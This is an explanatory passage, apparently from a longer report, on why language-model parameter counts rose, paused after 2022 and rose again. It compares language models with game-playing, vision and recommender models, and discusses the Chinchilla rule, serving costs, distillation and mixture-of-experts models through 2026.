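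AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had fewer parameters than AlexNet but took almost five orders of magnitude more compute to train. Shah expected AlphaZero to need about two orders of magnitude more compute per parameter, because a game of Go lasts a couple of hundred moves. Other readers of the survey pointed out that AlphaZero also had to produce its training data by playing against itself.

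Before each move in these practice games, AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to look ahead through possible continuations, a procedure called tree search. A 200-move game therefore took about 160,000 passes through the network. AlexNet used an existing set of labelled pictures and needed only one forward pass and one backward pass for each picture.

The two networks also reused their parameters to different degrees. A convolutional layer reuses its filters at every position, so each filter parameter accounts for 128 operations per pass on an 8 × 8 chessboard (64 multiplications and 64 additions) and 722 on a 19 × 19 Go board. AlexNet averages only about 24 operations per parameter, because most of its parameters are in its final layers, which use each parameter once per picture.

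These figures give a rough comparison for chess. The table counts AlexNet's backward pass as two forward passes and includes only the practice games for AlphaZero.

| | AlexNet | AlphaZero (chess) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 117 million pictures (1.3 million, 90 times each) | 44 million games | 0.4 |
| Passes through the network per example | 3 | 160,000 | 53,000 |
| Operations per parameter per pass | 24 | 128 | 5 |
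| Operations per parameter in total | 8.4 × 10⁹ | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | About 107,000 |

The total difference is about five orders of magnitude per parameter. This assumes a chess game lasts 200 moves, which is typical of Go, and a more realistic length would make the difference somewhat smaller.

Nearly all of AlphaZero's compute went into playing practice games. DeepMind updated the network's parameters 700,000 times, using 4,096 board positions each time. By the same count, these updates took about 1.1 × 10¹² operations per parameter, around 0.1% of the compute spent on practice games. That is still 130 times AlexNet's figure, or about two orders of magnitude more, which is what Shah had expected. The practice games account for the other three orders of magnitude between AlexNet and AlphaZero.

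DeepMind had a reason to keep its game-playing network small, because the network had to play practice games to produce its training data. Doubling its size would roughly double the computation needed for each game, so the same total computation would allow about half as many games or a shallower search. A language model doesn't have to generate its pretraining data because people have already written the text.

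AlphaZero may also have been too small. One reader suggested that developers who didn't use scaling laws to plan their models usually made them too small for their compute. If so, part of the size difference between game-playing and language models came from a mistake rather than from the nature of games.

### Vision models before and after the transformer

If the transformer increased the returns to scale in every field, vision models should have grown faster once they adopted it. Google introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT) in October 2020. It cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes the patches the way a language model processes tokens.

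| Vision model | Developer | Date | Architecture | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | 2012 | Convolutional | 60 million |
| ResNeXt-101, largest version | Facebook | May 2018 | Convolutional | 829 million |
| ViT-Huge | Google | October 2020 | Transformer | 632 million |
| ViT-G | Google | June 2021 | Transformer | 1.8 billion |
| SEER, largest version | Meta | February 2022 | Convolutional | 10 billion |
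| ViT-22B | Google | February 2023 | Transformer | 22 billion |
| DINOv3, largest version | Meta | August 2025 | Transformer | 7 billion |

Vision models grew by about 0.2 OOMs a year from AlexNet to the 2018 ResNeXt, and by 0.66 OOMs a year from ViT-Huge to ViT-22B. The second rate overstates the acceleration because ViT-Huge was smaller than ResNeXt, the largest convolutional network from two years earlier. From ResNeXt to ViT-22B, growth was only 0.3 OOMs a year. The table includes a few prominent dense models, so a different selection would change these rates.

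Meta's SEER further weakens the case for the transformer, because it reached 10 billion parameters with a convolutional network. Meta trained it on about a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures. In October 2023, DeepMind researchers trained convolutional networks on four billion labelled pictures and found that they matched vision transformers trained with similar compute. In Google's original ViT experiments, the transformer had needed only a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Even that advantage is small compared with most estimates of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

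Convolutional networks already processed all parts of a picture in parallel, so in vision the transformer removed no bottleneck like the LSTM's need to read one token at a time. The transformer's small effect in vision is evidence against the idea that transformers always make very large models worthwhile, but it is much weaker evidence that replacing the LSTM made little difference in language.

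Vision models remained much smaller than language models even after adopting the transformer. When Google trained ViT-22B, its largest dense language model, PaLM, had about 25 times as many parameters. Some systems that process images did become very large, but mainly because they contained a language model. DeepMind's Flamingo, a 2022 model that answers questions about images, had 80 billion parameters. Its language model, Chinchilla, accounted for 70 billion of them, and the network that processed the images had fewer than half a billion.

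### Data and reused parameters in vision

In its 2021 survey, Epoch AI suggested that vision models may have been smaller because they ran short of training data, needed more compute per parameter, or had architectures that gained less from size. It also suggested that language researchers may have been ahead in experimenting with large models, perhaps because they had more resources.

A shortage of data is the explanation with the clearest support. Shah thought that ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled pictures, had effectively limited the size of vision models. Google's GPipe experiments in 2018 allow an unusually close comparison, because the same team used the same software for both vision and translation. Its ImageNet classifier had 557 million parameters, while its translation model, which had far more training data, had 6 billion. The two networks had different architectures,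 so the elevenfold difference can't all be due to data. But the company's budget and the lack of a way to split models among chips can't explain it.

Vision models grew when developers went beyond ImageNet. Facebook trained its 2018 ResNeXt on Instagram pictures and used the hashtags as labels. Google's first ViT did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but did better after training on a private collection of 300 million pictures, which Google had already used in 2017. As with text, the largest companies therefore had more data before 2018 than most of their published models used.

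Convolutional networks reuse the same parameters across an image, so parameter count is a poor measure of progress in vision. Microsoft's ResNet-152, a convolutional network from 2015, was far deeper and more accurate than AlexNet and needed roughly 16 times as much computation for each picture. It still had about as many parameters, because it added many more convolutional layers but dropped AlexNet's large final layers.

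Vision transformers also use a lot of compute for their size. Google trained ViT-22B for 177,000 steps on about 65,000 pictures at a time, with 256 patches per picture, or about 3 trillion patches in total. By the formula 6ND, this took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3, although ViT-22B had only an eighth as many parameters. Google thus had as much compute available for a vision model as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, but used it mainly to process more data. Hoffmann and colleagues had already argued for training smaller models on more text, which may have influenced this choice.

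### Recommender systems and lookup tables

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products to show each person, grew even larger than language models. The largest system in Epoch AI's 2021 survey was a recommender from Facebook with 12 trillion parameters, almost 70 times as many as GPT-3. It combined very large lookup tables with fairly small neural networks and did not use a transformer.

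The tables have a row of numbers for each value of a category, such as a user, a web page or a product. A table with a row of 100 numbers for each of 10 billion items has a trillion parameters. To score one product for one person, the system looks up only the relevant rows. If it reads 1,000 rows, it uses 100,000 parameters, or one ten-millionth of the table.

Recommenders show that companies could store and train trillions of parameters without a new architecture when the extra parameters required little computation to use. Each new user or product adds a row to a lookup table, so the parameter count can grow with the business even if the method stays the same. In a dense language model, by contrast, each added parameter increases the computation for every token, so the growth from GPT-1 to PaLM required extra computation that the growth of lookup tables did not.

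Epoch AI noted that language models had long been larger than models in other fields because of their vocabulary tables, as in Hiero, a translation system from 2005. Their larger size at the start of 2018 is therefore not evidence that language models had always gained more from size.

### Fields that influenced one another

A comparison group is most useful when the event under study doesn't affect it. Vision and game-playing models don't meet this condition. If DeepMind moved researchers and computing time from games to language after seeing GPT-3, the growth of language models would have slowed that of game-playing models. The gap between the two fields would then overstate how much the special features of language sped up the growth of language models.

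The gap in growth between language and vision models looks too small because vision researchers borrowed from language research. They took the transformer, pretraining on unlabelled data and the practice of measuring how performance improves with scale. When vision models grew after 2020, their architecture changed, their datasets grew and researchers' belief in scale strengthened, all at the same time. SEER and DeepMind's later convolutional networks partly separate the effect of architecture from that of data, but researchers built both after seeing what size could achieve in language models.

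The comparison counts most against explanations that should apply equally to every field. Vision researchers also had access to faster chips, richer companies and software for splitting models, yet their models grew much less. Language models may still have needed these conditions to grow. But for them to grow so much faster, developers also needed abundant text that they didn't have to label or generate, and a reason to spend most of their extra compute on parameters.

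## Why language models stopped growing after 2022 and grew again

After 2022, developers kept building language models from transformers and spending more to train them. Epoch AI's trend line for the five models with the most training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. But the largest dense model that any developer described in 2024 was smaller than the largest of 2022, so the transformer and larger budgets did not determine model size by themselves. When sizes rose again in 2025 and 2026, the growth came from mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

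### More compute in a smaller model

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version is a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters, about a quarter fewer than Megatron-Turing NLG, but Meta trained it on far more text. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study of 3D-printing defects that fine-tuned a small Llama model, gives the total as about 15 trillion tokens.

| | Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | Llama 3.1 (2024) | Ratio |
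|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 530 billion | 405 billion | 0.76 |
| Training tokens | 270 billion | 15 trillion | 56 |
| Training compute by the formula 6ND | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 42 |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model was smaller than PaLM but performed much better, and credits a better understanding of scaling laws. For the compute used to train it, the Kaplan rule recommends about 16 trillion parameters. The Chinchilla rule, under which model size and training text grow at about the same rate, recommends far fewer. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections for large budgets imply about 490 billion parameters by one method and a little under 290 billion by another, and Meta chose a size between the two.

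The same projections can explain the length of the pause. By the first method, a model with 520 billion parameters should be trained with 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 49 times what Microsoft and NVIDIA used for Megatron-Turing NLG. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 49-fold increase takes about 2.4 years. A developer who adopted the Chinchilla rule in 2022 therefore had no reason to build a larger dense model until about 2024, even with a fast-growing budget.

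But many models of these years were much smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their compute, so the rule can't be the only reason that models shrank. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 8 billion parameters, 36 trillion training tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 4,500 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Alibaba used more than five times GPT-3's compute to train a model less than a twentieth of its size.

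### Estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their current models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated the sizes of two of them from their prices and how fast they generated text. For each token a model generates, the chips have to read the parameters it uses from memory. A larger model is therefore slower, or it needs more chips and costs more to run. Erdil assumed that an hour on an NVIDIA H200 chip was worth $3, and calculated how quickly and cheaply a company could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it.

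| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $60 | Not given | About 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 | Not estimated |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100 to 150 | About 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 | About 400 billion |

GPT-4o's price and speed suggested that it was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive. A company with a very efficient setup might have been able to run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, while only breaking even. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs, which implied that Sonnet was much smaller than GPT-4.

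Erdil warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and he called his figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a guess. GPT-4's size is also uncertain because OpenAI never disclosed it, and The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives 1.8 trillion parameters only as a reported number.

A fast, cheap model can also be very large if it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. According to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. It writes about 400 tokens a second and costs $3 per million output tokens. Newer chips explain some of that speed, but price and speed are still better evidence of active parameters than of total size. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters than GPT-4 did, its total could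 be well above 200 billion.

Models that anyone can download provide firmer evidence than GPT-4o, whose true size is uncertain. In December 2024, the two that scored highest on an index of many tests were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, and Erdil reported that both scored higher than the original GPT-4. Developers could therefore match the leading model of early 2023 with fewer parameters than GPT-3 had.

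### The cost of serving many users

Erdil dated the reversal to 2023 and thought a sudden rise in demand was one of the main causes. Before then, developers chose the model size that gave the best performance for a given training budget. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, companies had to run their models for far more people than they had expected. A developer trains a model once but pays to run it for every token users send or receive, and this running cost rises with the number of active parameters.

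*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added the cost of answering users' requests to the Chinchilla calculation. It found that a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

An example shows why. Suppose that 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens are the best division of a training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula shows how much extra text a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. With their values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the loss from limited text at the best division is 0.34/0.28, or 1.21, times the loss from limited size. If the developer multiplies the model's size by n and the amount of text by d, the total loss stays the same when

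n^(−0.34) + 1.21 × d^(−0.28) = 2.21

Halving the model's size raises the first term from 1 to 1.27. To compensate, d has to be about 2.4, so the developer needs 3.4 trillion tokens. Training then takes 21% more compute, because the model is half as large but processes 2.4 times as much text.

Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, because there is no backward pass. The smaller model uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per token, which offsets its extra training computation after 1.75 trillion tokens, or a billion requests of 1,750 tokens each. The table shows the computation required if a model processes 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime.

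| Parameters | Training tokens | Training (FLOP) | Serving 10 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 14.0 × 10²³ | 19.9 × 10²³ |
| 35 billion | 3.4 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10²³ | 14.1 × 10²³ |
| 17.5 billion | 16.2 trillion | 17.0 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 20.5 × 10²³ |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 29% less compute overall than the model that is best for training alone. Halving the size again would raise the total. A model with fewer than about 7 billion parameters could not reach the target loss with any amount of text, because its limited size alone would add more loss than the target allows.

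The last row probably understates the computation the smallest model needs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that performance kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of text to size overestimate how much extra text helps at such extremes. However, chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it, so serving a model costs more than this count of operations suggests, which favours smaller models.

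### Distillation, reasoning and synthetic data

Companies can also improve a small model by distilling a larger one. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next. In one form of distillation, it also learns from the probabilities a larger model gave to all the other possible tokens, so it gets more information from the same text. Meta did this when it pretrained a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, using the outputs of Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion.

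Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, both companies had trained larger models than these two, which they released in 2024. The fact that released models got smaller doesn't prove that developers stopped training large ones.

Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another reason to keep models small. If a model writes ten reasoning tokens for each token the user sees, serving the same visible text takes eleven times as much compute. In the example above, the smaller model would then save enough compute to offset its extra training after only about 160 billion visible tokens.

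In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek compared two models of the same design, V4-Flash with 284 billion total parameters and V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning tests when it could think for longer. It did worse on knowledge tests, which DeepSeek attributed to its smaller size, and on the hardest tasks that require a model to act over many steps. Longer reasoning can therefore make up for some of the difference in size, but not for facts the smaller model never stored.

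Synthetic data, which is training text that a model generates, has a similar effect. Generating it uses compute without adding parameters, and a smaller model needs less compute to generate it, as with AlphaZero's practice games. Erdil pointed out that a developer can follow the Chinchilla rule exactly and still use much more compute this way without enlarging the model.

A disappointing large model may also have discouraged developers from adding parameters. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the poor reception of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5.

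### Size changed while the base architecture stayed the same

Llama 3.1 is the clearest test of the causes proposed for the earlier growth. Meta made few changes to the architecture of Llama 2 and used almost fifty times as much compute as it had for the 70-billion-parameter version, but the new model was still smaller than PaLM. More compute therefore doesn't guarantee a larger model. Size also depends on how the developer divides the compute between parameters and training data, which depends on which scaling law the developer believes and how many people will use the model.

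The transformer's returns to scale can't explain the change either, because Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta all used dense transformers. Developers had changed their estimate of how much of the improvement came from model size and how much from the amount of training text. The transformer may still have enabled the growth before 2022, since developers had not returned to LSTMs in 2024. Meta still believed in scale and trained on 56 times as much text as Microsoft and NVIDIA had.

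The Chinchilla paper and the rise in demand came within a year of each other, so nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can tell how much each contributed to the estimated fall in the size of those companies' models. The two effects can be roughly separated in open models. The Chinchilla rule alone can explain why Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, but not why Qwen3-8B had only about 8 billion.

The results also count somewhat against rivalry as an explanation. If developers had wanted large models mainly for prestige, we would expect them to have kept announcing larger ones after they learned that smaller ones performed better, but most did not. GPT-4 may be an exception, since it came out a year after the Chinchilla paper with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters. But OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, so it wasn't using it for publicity.

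### Renewed growth through mixture-of-experts models

Developers began to publish much larger models again at the end of 2024, and nearly all were MoE models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier model from the French company Mistral, to explain their appeal. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. It matches the quality of the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with roughly the computation of a 13-billion-parameter model. However, the chips must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory.

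A developer can thus add experts without increasing the computation per token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in the previous version. The total number of parameters rose to 688 billion, while the number active for each token stayed at 33 billion.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reached a trillion total parameters with *Kimi K2* (2025). A year later, it announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026). The announcement didn't include the number of active parameters, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* both put it at 104 billion. Alibaba (2026) followed in August with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active.

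Mistral's models grew from 675 billion parameters (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025) to 1.05 trillion (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026). Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported 49 billion active parameters for the October preview of Mistral Large 4, while Mistral's page for the November release lists 52 billion.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Source |
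|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | *Kimi K2* |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% | Mistral AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Yicai Global |
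| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | Alibaba |
| Mistral Large 4 | November 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 5.0% | Mistral AI |
| Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5.0% | ABC Money |

Training compute did not rise in proportion to these parameter totals. Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula 6ND, with active parameters as N. That is less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's compute, though Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many total parameters. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a quarter of Llama 3.1's compute.

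The main drawback of a large total parameter count is now the memory it requires, and developers have found ways to reduce this. Amazon offers Ergo in several number formats, and according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*, the model takes 2.22 TB with 16-bit numbers but only 626 GB in a format based on 4-bit numbers. Moonshot AI also uses 4-bit parameters for Kimi K3. With the same memory per parameter as Ergo's 4-bit version, Kimi K3 would take about 1.6 TB, the memory of twenty 80 GB chips. Moonshot AI advises running it on at least 64 closely connected chips.

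The renewed growth, unlike the pause, therefore depended on a change in architecture. MoE layers are an architectural choice, though not a new one, since Shazeer and colleagues had used them with LSTMs in 2017. Moonshot AI also replaced ordinary attention in 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers with a version that keeps a running state of fixed size, much as a recurrent network does.

Developers who publish their models are also visibly competing over size again. Moonshot AI boasted that its models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. Mistral executives told Franzen that the nickname "Le Chonk" was a nod to fans who had wanted the company to build a massive model. Both companies evidently expected a high parameter count to attract attention, though neither remark shows that prestige determined the size.

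### Total or active parameters

Every MoE model in the table has fewer active parameters than GPT-3's 175 billion. Kimi K3, the largest, has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but only 59% as many active ones. Language models have grown again in total size, but among models of known size, PaLM, a dense model from 2022, still has the most active parameters, at 540 billion.

Active parameter counts have been rising too, though from a low starting point. Between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, total size grew by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and active size by about 0.3. Both rates are less than half the 0.9 that Villalobos and colleagues measured for the years after 2018.

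The measured growth rate depends as much on the starting point as on the count. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that leading models have grown by about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. The record for total size rose by about 10% a year from the MoE model WuDao 2.0 in 2021 to Kimi K3, or by about 40% a year if the starting point is the dense Megatron-Turing NLG.

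Neither the total nor the active parameter count fully describes what an MoE model can do. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) includes a test of how well a small classifier can tell true statements from false ones from a model's internal numbers. Larger dense models gave lower error rates. An MoE version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters had an error rate of 0.044. The trend for dense models in the same family gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion, so the MoE model performed like a dense one with about 13 billion. A Gemma 4 MoE model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters performed like a dense one with about 15 billion.

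On a logarithmic scale, both results are closer to the total parameter count than to the active count. If this held for Kimi K3, the model would be equivalent to a dense model larger than PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. But that is a long extrapolation from two much smaller models on one kind of test.

### Erdil's forecasts and the undisclosed models

Erdil expected models to grow again. The change from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule could happen only once, and he thought demand would grow more slowly than it had after GPT-4. Better chips would also make larger models affordable to run. In December 2024, he gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

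Nobody can check this for the companies he had in mind, because OpenAI and Anthropic published no sizes for GPT-5 or Claude 4. Among developers who do publish sizes, Moonshot AI was the first in the table to pass 1.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, more than a year after Erdil's date. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) says Anthropic's Mythos and Fable have an estimated several trillion parameters, but it gives no figure from the company.

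A newer method estimates the size of closed models from the facts they recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li of Pine AI, uses facts that a model can't work out from other facts. For example, if a company could have been founded in any year of a 500-year period, the model needs about 9 bits of its parameters to store the right one. Li asked models 1,400 such questions and used 89 open models to find how recall rises with size. According to Alan D. Thompson, the method puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

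Even the bottom of that range is above GPT-4's reported size. But the best estimate is more than three times the size of Kimi K3, so researchers have no open models near that size to check it against. A developer could also improve recall by training on better text or repeating facts more often, which would make a model look larger than it is.

Erdil also forecast a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the new generation appeared, a period that ends in about 2028. In the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, the largest open models grew 2.8-fold in total size. At that pace, they would grow more than tenfold in less than two and a half years.
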